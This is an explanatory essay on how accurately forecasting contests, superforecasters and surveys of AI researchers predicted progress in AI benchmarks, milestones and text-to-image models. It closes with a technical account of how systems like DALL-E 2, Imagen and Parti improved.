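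A reader of the 2022 results argued that the forecasters should have been less certain, because researchers had barely tried MATH when the contest opened, and scores on a new benchmark can rise very quickly once they do. On LAMBADA, a test in which a program has to supply the last word of a passage, the best score went from 7.3% to 49% within a year of publication. The reader thought even a score of 80% on MATH had deserved more than a 5% chance, but admitted not having forecast this beforehand. The argument is still a good one, because anyone could have looked up LAMBADA in 2021. It supports treating a score of 50% on MATH as a real possibility, though not as the expected result.

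### The second year

Steinhardt's group spent a meeting on the question, and on 17 July 2022 he registered his own forecasts for June 2023 as probability distributions, with his reasoning, in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*.

This time, scores on both benchmarks rose by 19 points in a year, about as much as he had expected. The best MATH score, 69.6%, came from a version of GPT-4 with extra training on mathematics and fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, slightly below his median. GPT-4 itself scored 86.4% on MMLU, which was at his 66th percentile, slightly above his median.

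His reasoning was a little less accurate than his numbers. He had listed possible improvements and could easily imagine them adding about 14 points on MATH. That was too few, partly because he forgot that a new model would have more training data as well as more parameters. His final forecast was higher than the list implied because he had also looked at the overall trend. Someone who saw only his percentiles might have given him too much credit for foreseeing the details, although most of the improvements he listed did happen.

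The Metaculus crowd did about as well. On the day Steinhardt registered his forecasts, it expected slightly more progress than he did on both benchmarks, and he judged it slightly better overall. A commenter on *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* gives what seems to be its median for MMLU as 83%, about 3 points below the result. Steinhardt ranked the forecasters like this:

1. the Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt himself, almost level
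2. the AI experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament
3. the superforecasters in that tournament
4. the Hypermind crowd

Hypermind came last because of its MMLU forecast. When Steinhardt made his forecasts, Hypermind's median forecast for June 2023 was 72.5%. He said publicly that this looked too low, because combining the strengths of Chinchilla and Minerva would give about 74.2% without any new advances. Hypermind's forecasts stayed open until 14 August, so participants had four weeks to respond to his argument, but the result still fell far outside their distribution. They did better on MATH, where their distribution was narrow and contained the actual result.

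In the discussion of these results, a reader asked whether Hypermind's 2023 forecast included entries from 2021 that nobody had updated, which would have pulled it down. The MATH forecast can't have included many, because its distribution was narrow and contained 69.6%, while the crowd in 2021 had expected only 21% for 2023. If old entries explain the MMLU miss, people must have updated their MATH forecasts and neglected their MMLU ones. That's possible, since Minerva had made MATH the more exciting benchmark.

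A participant in both contests offered other reasons. They thought Hypermind's traders were less informed, and suspected that the site's display of current scores had encouraged people who knew little to guess close to those scores. They had also skipped the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's result "many months before the public". Part of the crowd's surprise in March 2023 therefore came from not knowing a result that a company had already measured.

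After the second year, Steinhardt changed his mind about experts. He now thought they could forecast benchmarks quite well if they worked at it, gave numbers and had some small reward for being right. He also recognized that researchers who volunteer public forecasts are more likely to be good at forecasting. He had made only two forecasts himself, less than three weeks after Minerva's results showed how far scores could jump, a warning the 2021 forecasters did not have.

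### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the largest comparison of experts with superforecasters. It had 172 questions and 169 participants, of whom the institute counts 80 as experts and 89 as superforecasters. The tournament focused mainly on catastrophes by 2100 from AI, nuclear war, disease or climate change, but the organisers added many short-range questions so they could measure accuracy sooner.

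Participants forecast first alone and then in teams, where they read each other's reasons and tried to change each other's minds. The organisers paid for persuasive arguments as well as for accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) reports that few people changed their minds. In the comments below it, participants described the work as tiring. One spent about 90 minutes on one initial forecast about pandemics, and often waited more than a week for a reply from mostly anonymous teammates.

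Another commenter there pointed to the dropout rates, 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts. The experts who stayed were unusually interested in debating existential risks. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and risks from AI are a major concern in that movement. These experts probably expected faster progress than most of their colleagues did, so their forecasts aren't a good guide to what the average AI researcher thought in 2022.

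Minerva came out near the deadline for the first set of forecasts, and the superforecasters seem to have missed it. Their initial 95th percentile forecast for MATH in 2024 was 55%, which Minerva had already nearly reached. They then raised their forecasts, and one participant cited Steinhardt's first-year results as a warning against underestimating progress. The forecasts became final on 31 October, a month before ChatGPT was released.

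When Steinhardt assessed the tournament in August 2023, the outcomes for 2024 weren't known. He used the latest Metaculus forecasts instead, reasoning that the crowd had an extra year of information and had done well so far. If a group's forecasts are well calibrated, a result has a 5% chance of exceeding its 95th percentile. Metaculus put the chance of exceeding the superforecasters' 95th percentile at about 25% on MATH and 50% on MMLU, and the chance of exceeding the domain experts' at about 15% and 30%. Judging one forecast by another is risky, but the two groups later ranked in the same order on the actual results.

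The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) scored the 38 questions that had resolved by then. Four of them concerned AI performance: scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a reading test with multiple-choice questions about long texts, and a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The two groups had given these outcomes the following probabilities:

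| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The institute's summary calls these the probabilities of "the achieved outcomes", without defining the phrase. They are probably the chances of a score at least as high as the actual one and, for the Olympiad, of a gold by 2025, since nobody would put 43.5% on one exact score when dozens are possible. The date is also uncertain. Steinhardt says the benchmark questions asked about 2024 and 2030, while a post by the Forecasting Research Institute gives June 2025. With an extra year for systems to improve, the same score would be less impressive, and a forecast that missed it would look worse.

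If the natural reading is right, the experts' forecasts on the three benchmarks were not very bad. The outcomes fell at about the 79th, 75th and 57th percentiles of their forecasts. All three were above the median, but an outcome at or above the 75th percentile should occur about a quarter of the time. The superforecasters underestimated progress much more clearly, with outcomes at about their 91st, 93rd and 80th percentiles, even though they made their final forecasts after seeing MATH scores jump by 43 points.

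Olympiad gold surprised both groups. The experts had given it an 8.6% chance, close to Paul Christiano's figure of just under 8%. The superforecasters thought it about a quarter as likely as the experts did.

### How unlikely were all four together?

It is tempting to multiply the probabilities. For the superforecasters,

0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 ≈ 0.000031

or about 1 in 32,000. For the domain experts the product is about 0.002, or 1 in 500. On these figures, the superforecasters had met with an astronomical piece of bad luck or had badly misunderstood AI.

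But the four outcomes weren't independent, since a language model that gets better at reasoning is likely to improve on MATH, on MMLU and at the Olympiad. At the other extreme, a gold medal might never happen without the other three. The chance of all four would then equal the chance of the gold medal, the least likely outcome, which the superforecasters put at 2.3% (1 in 43) and the experts at 8.6% (1 in 12). The joint probability can't be higher than that, because all four outcomes can't happen more often than the least likely one.

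The truth is somewhere between 1 in 32,000 and 1 in 43, and an invented example suggests that it is much nearer the second. Suppose the superforecasters had seen a 10% chance of a breakthrough in language models. If it came, the required QuALITY score was certain, while the chances of the other outcomes were 93% for MATH, 72% for MMLU and 23% for the Olympiad. Without it, those three were impossible and QuALITY had about an 11% chance. These assumptions reproduce all four of their separate forecasts. Yet the chance of everything happening is now

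0.10 × 0.93 × 0.72 × 1 × 0.23 ≈ 0.015

or about 1 in 65. One shared cause has made the result about 500 times as likely, and the superforecasters have mainly made a single mistake, about the breakthrough.

Even with independent questions, 1 in 32,000 sounds worse than it is. Each probability is the chance of doing at least that well, and multiplying four such numbers always gives something small. A forecaster whose median was exactly right every time would get ½ × ½ × ½ × ½, or 1 in 16. We can ask instead how often a perfectly calibrated forecaster would get a product as small as *x* over four independent questions. The answer is

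*x* (1 + *L* + *L*²/2 + *L*³/6), where *L* = ln(1/*x*)

For the superforecasters' product, this comes to about 0.8%, or 1 in 130. For the experts' product, it is about 13%, so their result could easily be chance. Correlation between the questions would make four high results more likely, so both figures are best treated as lower limits. The superforecasters were probably too pessimistic about AI. The experts may have been too, but four questions aren't enough to show it.

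### Were forecasters too cautious about everything?

The same forecasters expected too much of green technology. The Forecasting Research Institute puts the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity at $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million, which is 60 times the actual amount.

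The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and hydrogen, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen. Different experts answered the two sets of questions, and the AI experts may have known something that the superforecasters didn't. But people may also tend to be optimistic about the technology they work on, and in 2022 that optimism happened to be right about AI. Four AI outcomes are too few to tell which explanation is correct.

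Across all resolved questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which could be chance. Superforecasters and experts were both much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore described the two groups' overall performance as equal when it announced the results, even though superforecasters had done noticeably worse on AI.

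Individual participants failed to beat two simple algorithms, "no change" and trend extrapolation. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which gave weak evidence that the median beat "no change" but not that it beat trend extrapolation.

This result is only weak evidence about AI in particular. The institute attributes the algorithms' success partly to the choice of questions, many of which were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Predicting no change works very well for whether a country will use a nuclear weapon this year, but it would have been a terrible forecast of MATH scores from 2021 to 2023. Still, the result is a reason not to treat the participants' forecasts as the best anyone could have made.

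### A wider check

The contests covered so far included only a handful of AI benchmarks. A larger set of questions comes from a tournament that Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker, commissioned from Metaculus in 2019. It had 111 questions, due to resolve between six months and more than six years later, and 69 had clear answers by June 2023. Besides benchmark scores, the questions covered computing hardware, the number of papers in various branches of AI research, and economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies.

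Open Philanthropy (2023) published a staff member's review of the Metaculus crowd's forecasts. Over all 69 questions, the forecasts weren't biased towards slow or fast progress, since the outcomes were spread evenly over the forecast percentiles. But the crowd underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated computing hardware and publications. It also slightly overestimated the economic indicators, though that could be chance.

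The same forecasters underestimated progress on test scores and overestimated it on much else. The reviewer thought this fitted the view that AI improves surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while its wider impact lags, but gave several reasons to doubt that view. The hardware questions relied partly on a list of the 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations and have little to do with training AI. Counts of new papers over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on the growth of a field. Most of the questions came due before ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released or very soon after, so the review can't show whether the wider impact caught up later.

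The crowd also wasn't very accurate. The review used a version of the logarithmic score in which higher is better and zero is the score for treating every answer in the allowed range as equally likely. The average was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on Metaculus, and about 30% of the forecasts did no better than zero. Either the questions were harder or the forecasters were less interested, and the prize money didn't make up for it. An earlier Metaculus series on AI, with a mix of the site's top forecasters and AI safety experts, had averaged 1.77 on its 11 resolved numerical questions.

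Forecasts looking about two years ahead were no less accurate than those looking less than a year ahead. Accuracy also did not improve with the number of forecasters, but every question had at least 25, and adding people to a crowd of that size usually makes little difference.

The reviewer found no common cause for the largest errors. Minerva arrived on the last day before the deadline, but the reviewer found no similarly late paper that had upset a sensible forecast in these cases. When forecasts were too high, the outcome was more likely to fall below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th, so the crowd was overconfident in that direction as well.

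## Did AI researchers' own surveys see the milestones coming?

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament included few experts, and they were unusually interested in catastrophe. The best record of what ordinary AI researchers expected is a series of surveys that Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led since 2016. She and her colleagues asked published researchers to predict when AI would reach particular milestones, and some of those predictions can now be checked because their dates have passed.

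### Who answered

| Survey held | Source of names | Replies | Response rate | 50% date for machines beating people at every task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2016 | Two conferences | 352 | 21% | 2061 |
| Summer 2022 | The same two | about 740 | 17% | 2060 |
| October 2023 | Six venues | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 |
| December 2024 | Six venues | 2,052 | 10% | 2042 |

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) reported the first round in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* They wrote to 1,634 people who had published in 2015 at NIPS (now NeurIPS) or ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences. Respondents had fewer citations than a sample of non-respondents and had spent less time in the field (8.6 years against 11.1). The survey therefore leaned slightly towards junior researchers, though neither seniority nor citations predicted when someone expected human-level AI.

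The survey included 32 narrow milestones, such as folding laundry, beating the best players at the video game Angry Birds, writing a good high-school history essay and proving theorems fit for a top journal. Respondents estimated when each would become feasible for a leading lab. Each person saw only a few milestones, so each 2016 estimate comes from at least 24 people but usually fewer than 50.

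The 2022 round repeated the questions in the same words. Only 45 of its roughly 740 respondents had also answered in 2016, so comparing the two rounds mostly means comparing different people in the same profession.

### Grading the 2016 answers

In February 2023 Levermore judged that AI had met 10 of the 32 milestones, and he estimated from the panel's answers that they had expected about 9. The panel's forecasts had a Brier score of 0.19, which is better than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying 50%.

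That is decent but not brilliant. Giving every milestone a 31% chance, the share that happened, would have scored 0.21. But nobody knew that share in 2016, and getting the overall rate about right was itself an achievement.

Levermore also rescored the panel's forecasts with all the dates moved. The score was 0.27 when he multiplied the panel's expected times by 1.5 and 0.26 when he divided them by 1.5. He concluded that the panel had the speed of progress about right. The scores were less even when he used a factor of 1.2, at 0.25 for later dates and 0.21 for earlier dates.

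These comparisons are fragile because Levermore rounded down between the dates by which respondents gave a milestone a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. A milestone with a 10% chance by year 3 and a 50% chance by year 10 counted as 10% until year 10. Moving the 50% date slightly later can therefore turn a forecast of 50% into one of 10%. If the milestone was met, this raises its Brier score from 0.25 to 0.81. Three or four such changes would account for the whole rise from 0.19 to 0.25.

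The essayist Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, graded the same survey later in 2023 by comparing the panel's even-odds dates with the years in which judges thought AI had met each milestone. He counted six milestones that the panel had dated too early and six it had dated too late, and called the forecasts "just right". Only once had the panel been 90% sure of something that didn't happen, which was AI beating people at Angry Birds. (His table seems to contain seven or eight dates that were too early, depending on whether half a year counts, but that hardly affects the verdict.)

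Alexander's most striking example is the history essay. The panel gave even odds that AI would manage it by 2023, the year he ruled that it had. But Levermore used only the answers of respondents who gave years rather than probabilities, and Alexander's dates appear to come from the same answers. When Grace and colleagues combined the answers to both wordings, the date for even odds was 2026.

With the combined dates and Alexander's own rulings, about eight milestones arrived early and four were overdue. By that count, the 2016 panel still did fairly well but tended to underestimate progress.

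### The 2022 panel

Alexander then graded the 2022 answers, which look much worse. Nine milestones came before the date by which the panel gave them even odds, and none came on time or late.

| Milestone | Ruled met | 2016 panel's date | 2022 panel's date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2019 | 2027 |
| Group unfamiliar objects into classes | 2021 | 2020–21 | 2025 |
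| Write simple Python programs | 2021 | 2026 | 2025 |
| Learn to sort very long lists of numbers | 2022 | 2021 | 2027 |
| Answer simple factual questions better than an expert | 2022 | 2021 | 2026–27 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 2022 | 2026 | 2027 |
| Answer questions that have no definite answer | 2022 | 2026 | 2032 |
| Explain a program's moves in a computer game | 2022 | 2026 | 2031 |
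| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2023 | 2025 |

Eight of the nine milestones each came before the date by which the panel gave it a 10% chance, so by the panel's own figures each was a surprise of more than 3.3 bits. Alexander loosely describes these eight as outside the panel's 90% confidence interval.

AI had already met three of the nine milestones when the survey went out. In 2019, for example, a program called Pluribus beat professional players, including a World Series of Poker champion, yet three years later the panel predicted that AI would not reach this milestone until 2027.

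According to Alexander's judges, ChatGPT met another five milestones about three months after the survey closed. He doesn't list them, but the five dated 2022 in the table fit his description. The panel had expected them to take between four and ten years. The right answer was arguably zero years, because the survey counted a task as feasible if a leading lab could do it within a year, and OpenAI already had the models behind ChatGPT.

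The nine-to-nil count is less damning than it sounds, because Alexander was writing in 2023 and the earliest date the panel gave for any milestone was 2024 (again for Angry Birds). No forecast could yet have proved too early, so any error he found had to be a forecast that was too late. The 2016 answers were seven years old by then, long enough for both kinds of error to appear.

Three months is also a very short time. Suppose a forecaster thinks a task is equally likely to fall at any moment, and has a median wait of *m* years. The chance of success within *t* years is then

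1 − 2<sup>−*t*/*m*</sup>

If the median forecast for a task is five years, the chance of it being achieved in the first three months is only 3.4%. ChatGPT would therefore have fallen outside the forecast interval of anybody who thought these tasks were a few years off. The five results also came from a single program, so they are closer to one mistake than to five. This defence doesn't apply to poker, Python or the grouping of objects, where the panel was wrong about what had already happened.

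### Do researchers always give the same number of years?

Alexander suggests that AI researchers did so much worse with six more years of evidence because respondents don't really forecast a date. They pick a number of years that fits how hard the task sounds. In either 2016 or 2022, they might say "six years" to mean that a problem is difficult but good people are working on it. If AI then does the task in 2023, the 2016 forecast looks much better than the 2022 one, though neither group knew anything about 2023. He borrows the idea from Platt's Law, a joke that human-level AI is always 30 years away.

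If the explanation were completely right, every date should have slipped by six years between the surveys. If respondents had been forecasting real dates and had learned nothing new, the dates shouldn't have moved at all. Alexander found a median slip of three years, which is exactly halfway. (The mean was about one year, because three dates came forward by 14, 24 and 29 years.)

That average combines two very different groups. For the 13 milestones that the 2016 panel had expected by about 2024, the median slip was five years over the six years between surveys, close to what Alexander's explanation predicts. The median slip was only one year for the 19 milestones expected in 2026 or later. Most of the nine milestones in the table above followed the first group's pattern, with a median slip of five years, which is why the 2022 panel missed them so badly.

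The second group moved so little because of round numbers. In 2016 the panel's median answer was exactly ten years for 15 of the 32 milestones. In 2022 it was exactly five years for 16 of them. Respondents in 2022 were more optimistic, but they seem to have expressed it by choosing a smaller round number, which moved the usual forecast from 2026 to 2027.

The 2022 panel gave much shorter forecasts than the 2016 panel for the hardest-sounding tasks. It expected AI to match the best students in the Putnam competition, a very difficult mathematics contest for undergraduates, in 5 years rather than 35. The forecast for proving publishable theorems fell from 50 years to 15. Now that AI has reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad, the later panel's date of 2027 for the Putnam looks far better than the earlier panel's 2051.

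Some slipping in forecast dates is reasonable. If you expected a robot to fold laundry by 2021 and it still can't in 2022, you have to move your date. In the simple model above, where a task is equally likely to be achieved at any moment, a forecaster should give the same median wait every year until it happens. A forecaster who keeps answering "six years" might not have thought about the question, or might have thought about it and seen no sign of when the task will be achieved.

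The next survey went against the constant-distance explanation. Grace and colleagues asked about the same 32 tasks again in October 2023, 14 months after the previous round. If respondents had still thought each task was the same number of years away, the predicted dates would have moved more than a year later. They moved one year earlier on average, with 21 tasks predicted sooner than before and 11 later. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had evidently made people reconsider. Alexander's explanation works fairly well for near-term tasks between 2016 and 2022, when most researchers could still ignore language models, but poorly after that.

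### Other explanations

The judges may have been too generous. One milestone was to answer easily searchable questions better than an expert with internet access, "having found the answers on the internet", but ChatGPT couldn't search the web when it came out. Another was to explain a machine's moves in any computer game that machines play well, and it seems doubtful that ChatGPT could do this in its first weeks. Alexander's rulings also aren't fully consistent. He counted transcribing accented speech and rebuilding a filmed scene from a new angle as achieved when he graded the 2016 survey, but not when he graded the 2022 survey.

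However, generous judging can't fully explain the 2022 panel's errors. If all five ChatGPT rulings were two years premature and the true date was 2024, the panel's dates for those milestones would still be between two and a half and eight years too late. And if we count speech and video as met in both gradings, eleven milestones arrived earlier than the panel predicted, instead of nine.

Questions about finished tasks are a more serious problem. AI Impacts kept every milestone on the list, even those AI had already met, so that the rounds would be comparable. Someone who sees "win at poker" on a list of future achievements may reasonably assume that the organisers mean something harder than what Pluribus did. A few respondents answered zero years, but most people don't expect to be asked when AI will do something it has already done. This could explain the answers for all three milestones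 that AI had met before the survey.

Alexander replies that the ChatGPT milestones serve as a control. Nobody had publicly achieved them when respondents answered, so the questions weren't odd, yet the panel was just as wrong. That seems right, so the fair case against the 2022 panel rests mainly on those five milestones and the history essay.

A third possibility is that respondents lacked the relevant expertise. That is a good reason to expect mediocre forecasts, but it doesn't explain why the two panels differ, because the 2016 panel had the same weakness and did better on most of these tasks. AI Impacts assigned milestones at random, so a specialist in robot arms might have to predict when AI could write a history essay. In 2016 a third of respondents said they had thought "very little" or "a little" about when human-level AI would arrive. People who worked on language models might well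 have made better forecasts.

### Language early, robots late

Levermore found that AI had progressed faster than the panel's 2016 forecasts in writing text and code, and slower in games and robotics. By Alexander's dates, AI could write simple Python programs five years earlier than the panel expected and answer open-ended questions four years earlier. The panel had also expected AI to beat the best players of StarCraft and Angry Birds by 2020 and to fold laundry by mid-2021, but Alexander still counted all three as unmet in 2023.

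The game milestones may be a poor test. AI Impacts asked what a leading lab could do if it chose to, and few leading labs made Angry Birds a priority. Some of the overdue game milestones may therefore have been feasible even though no one demonstrated them. This explanation is less convincing for laundry, since a robot that folds clothes would have plenty of buyers.

The 2016 panel had some idea of which milestones would come first. When Levermore randomly shuffled its forecasts among the milestones, the Brier score worsened from 0.19 to 0.31, though he tried only one shuffle. The 2022 panel had almost no idea. Alexander put the correlation between its expected order and the actual order at 0.1 to 0.2, where 0 is no relation and 1 is a perfect match. Half of the panel's dates fell in the same year, so its forecasts did little to rank the milestones.

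The surprises in these surveys were therefore mostly in language. A researcher who expected steady progress in every area would have predicted essay writing too late and robotics too early. In an average over all 32 milestones, those two errors could cancel out, and something like this happened in the 2016 grading.

### The date for everything

Newspapers usually report a different number from these surveys, the year by which researchers give machines a 50% chance of beating people at every task. It barely moved between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, from 2061 to 2060. It then dropped to 2047 in 2023 and to 2042 in the newest round, published in September 2026. The time from survey to forecast date shrank from 45 years to 18 over eight years of surveys, so these forecasts haven't followed Platt's Law.

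The newest figure is older than it looks, because respondents gave it in December 2024. According to Portfolio, the organisers removed people they had invited by mistake, which left 1,580 of the 2,052 respondents in the analysis. The title of AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* goes on "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". "Sooner" here compares one forecast with another. Machines haven't yet outperformed people at every task, so there is no outcome to compare with any of these forecasts.

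The shift towards earlier dates between the 2022 and 2023 surveys was probably a real change of opinion. The 2023 survey drew on four extra venues, and the mix of respondents can matter a lot. In 2016, respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia put the 50% date 30 years away, while those who had taken it in North America put it 74 years away. But the 2023 respondents from the two original conferences had views very similar to everyone else's. The wording of the question doesn't explain the shift either. Even the version that produced the later date in 2023 gave 34 years, less than the 37 years from both versions combined in 2022.

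A large change of date doesn't require a large surprise, though. As an invented example, suppose Ana sees a 45% chance that current methods will lead to human-level AI in 2040, and a 55% chance that they won't, in which case it will take until 2090. Her 50% date is 2090. Then a company releases an impressive chatbot. She had thought this 80% likely if current methods are good enough and 50% likely if they aren't, so about 64% likely overall. Her new probability for 2040 is

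(0.45 × 0.80) / (0.45 × 0.80 + 0.55 × 0.50) ≈ 0.57

Her 50% date has jumped from 2090 to 2040 because something happened that she thought probably would. That event carried about 0.65 bits of surprise, less than the 1 bit from a fair coin landing heads.

In April 2022, Google published a paper on PaLM, a language model built much like GPT-3 but with more computing power, and the Metaculus crowd moved its forecast date for general AI much earlier. One forecaster explained, "Even though these results were predictable, they still remove uncertainty." ChatGPT and GPT-4 later surprised many other people but hardly changed the crowd's date.

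People also revise their forecasts for reasons unrelated to new AI results. Between 2020 and 2022, Cotra moved her median date for AI that can do everything people can from 2052 to 2040. By Alexander's count, only one and a half of her four reasons concerned GPT models being more impressive than she had expected. She had also lowered her standard for what would qualify and corrected some assumptions, including one about the price of computing power.

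The forecasts also depend on how the milestone is defined. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a survey whose median respondent gave even odds that machines could do most human professions as well as a typical person by some time between 2040 and 2050. The newest AI Impacts date is almost the same, but it is for machines that can do every task, which is a much harder target. The similar dates therefore don't show that a decade of progress left researchers' expectations unchanged.

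Even with a fixed definition, quoting a single forecast year can mislead. In 2016 researchers gave a 10% chance that machines would beat people at every task by about 2025. By 2023 the date for a 10% chance had moved two years later, to 2027, while the date for a 50% chance had moved 14 years earlier. For this reason, Adamczewski recommends quoting at least two points on the distribution. Combining the 2023 answers about tasks and occupations, he summarised them as a 20% chance that full automation would be feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

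## Were the gains in text-to-image models unexpected?

The contests and surveys described above provide much less evidence about image generators than about language models. The two vision benchmarks in Steinhardt's contest tested recognition, not image generation. None of the 32 milestones in the AI Impacts surveys was to draw a picture from a description, and none of the four AI questions scored from the 2022 tournament concerned images.

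Without a forecast from before DALL-E 2, nobody can measure how surprising it was, and claims that it astonished experts rest only on reported surprise. There is some indirect evidence. Developers had published quality scores for years, and anyone could have extended the trend. After DALL-E 2 came out, a public bet and a Metaculus question recorded how quickly people expected its faults to disappear.

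### How image generators changed

Computers drew pictures from text long before 2022. WordsEye, a program from 2001, worked out the grammar of a description and then chose, sized and placed three-dimensional objects to match. *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation* (Yu, Xu et al., 2022) notes that WordsEye could handle counting, negation and exact positions, such as a ten-foot cat standing five feet behind a man. But it couldn't draw nearly as many things as the systems of 2022.

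In the late 2010s, many researchers used generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN has two parts that compete during training, one generating images and the other trying to tell them from real photographs. Early text-to-image GANs generated pictures of birds and flowers. Later ones were trained on about 82,000 everyday photographs with short captions from a collection called MS-COCO. GANs were difficult to train and often produced too narrow a range of pictures.

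By 2022 developers had changed the training data, how the program generates images and how it processes the description. The data came largely from the web. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (Saharia, Chan and colleagues, 2022) reports that Google's Imagen was trained on about 860 million pairs of images and captions, roughly 10,000 times the number of training photographs in MS-COCO.

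OpenAI's first DALL-E, from January 2021, had already combined web data with a method borrowed from language models. According to *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation* (2021), a compression program turned each picture of 256 × 256 pixels into a 32 × 32 grid of codes, each with 8,192 possible values. The main model learned to continue a caption with the 1,024 codes of its picture, just as a language model continues a sentence. To draw something new, it predicted the codes one after another, and the compression program turned them back into pixels. This can be slow, and *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history, mentions 30 seconds for a single picture.

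DALL-E 2 and Imagen use diffusion instead, which means that they learn to remove noise. During training, a program mixes a real picture *x* with random noise *ε*:

*z* = *αx* + *σε*

The numbers *α* and *σ* set how much of the picture remains and how much noise covers it. Developers train the model to predict the original picture from the noisy picture *z* and the caption, adjusting its parameters to reduce the squared error. They repeat this at every level of noise, from a light speckle to pure static. To make a new picture, the model starts from static and removes a little noise at a time.

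Imagen's developers found that it would follow a description well only with the help of a technique called guidance. They hid the caption for 10% of the training examples, so the model also learned to remove noise without one. When it draws, it estimates the noise both with and without the caption, and the program exaggerates the difference:

estimate used = without caption + *w* × (with caption − without caption)

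If *w* is 1, the caption has its ordinary influence. A higher *w* makes the picture match the caption better, but also makes the colours garish and unnatural. Saharia and colleagues found that rescaling extreme pixel values at each step let them use a much higher *w* without spoiling the picture.

The remaining change was in the text encoder, the part that turns a description into numbers that guide the drawing. DALL-E 2 relies on CLIP, an OpenAI program trained to match pictures with captions. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2022) describes the system, in which one model uses the caption to predict how CLIP would summarise a suitable picture, and a diffusion model then draws a picture to fit that summary. Imagen uses the text encoder of T5, a Google language model trained only on text.

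### Bigger models or better methods?

The clearest evidence on model size comes from Parti, a Google model. Yu and colleagues trained four sizes of it on the same data, with the same program for turning pictures into codes. They compared them using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), the standard measure of image quality. An image-recognition program reduces each picture to a list of features, and the FID measures how much the average and spread of those features differ between generated pictures and real photographs, so a lower score is better.

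| Parti's parameters | FID |
|---|---|
| 350 million | 14.10 |
| 750 million | 10.71 |
| 3 billion | 8.10 |
| 20 billion | 7.23 |

Making the model 57 times larger roughly halved its FID. The last step, from 3 to 20 billion parameters, lowered it by less than a point, but people still thought the larger model's picture matched the description better 63% of the time on a set of about 1,600 varied prompts. The larger model was also better at spelling. It could produce a sign saying "Very Deep Learning", while DALL-E 2, two months earlier, had struggled to produce one saying "deep learning".

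But size doesn't explain all of the improvement. Even the smallest Parti scored far better than the first DALL-E, which had several times as many parameters and an FID of about 28. (Saharia and colleagues give DALL-E's FID as 17.89, but the smallest Parti beats that too.) Parti had a better program for turning pictures into codes, and its developers found that guidance made pictures match their descriptions much better. Diffusion wasn't essential. Parti doesn't use it and works like the first DALL-E instead, yet its FID of 7.23 was practically the same as Imagen's 7.27.

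Enlarging Imagen's text encoder improved its pictures much more than enlarging its diffusion model from 300 million to 2 billion parameters. Saharia and colleagues also compared T5 and CLIP as text encoders. The two did about equally well on the simple captions of MS-COCO, but on DrawBench, a set of 200 harder prompts, people preferred the pictures made with T5 in all 11 categories. T5's encoder was far larger than CLIP's, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of size from the effect of training on text alone.

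Imagen benefited from a language model that already existed. Someone who had followed language models might have guessed that better text processing would lead to better images, though people who had followed only image generators would have had no reason to expect this gain.

### Was 2022 a sudden jump?

The published scores don't show an unexpected gain. The table gives the FID on MS-COCO for four GANs, which were trained on that dataset, and for the newer models, which weren't. GLIDE is a diffusion model that OpenAI described in December 2021.

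| System | Year | Trained on MS-COCO? | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnGAN | 2017 | Yes | 35.49 |
| DM-GAN | 2019 | Yes | 32.64 |
| DF-GAN | 2020 | Yes | 21.42 |
| XMC-GAN | 2021 | Yes | 9.33 |
| DALL-E | 2021 | No | about 28 |
| GLIDE | 2021 | No | 12.24 |
| DALL-E 2 | 2022 | No | 10.39 |
| Imagen | 2022 | No | 7.27 |
| Parti | 2022 | No | 7.23 |

In both groups, the largest improvement came by the end of 2021, before the famous releases of 2022. A forecaster who extended either trend would have expected excellent scores in 2022.

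But the FID is a poor guide to how impressive a picture looks. XMC-GAN has a better score than DALL-E 2, and Parti's is only two points better than XMC-GAN's. Yet when Yu and colleagues showed people pictures from Parti and XMC-GAN side by side, the viewers judged Parti's more realistic 92% of the time. The team also tested a program that returned the closest real photograph from Parti's training data. It scored 17.97, much worse than Parti, because it kept returning the same photographs and a lack of variety worsens the FID. So someone could have forecast the FID for 2022 almost perfectly and still have been amazed by the pictures.

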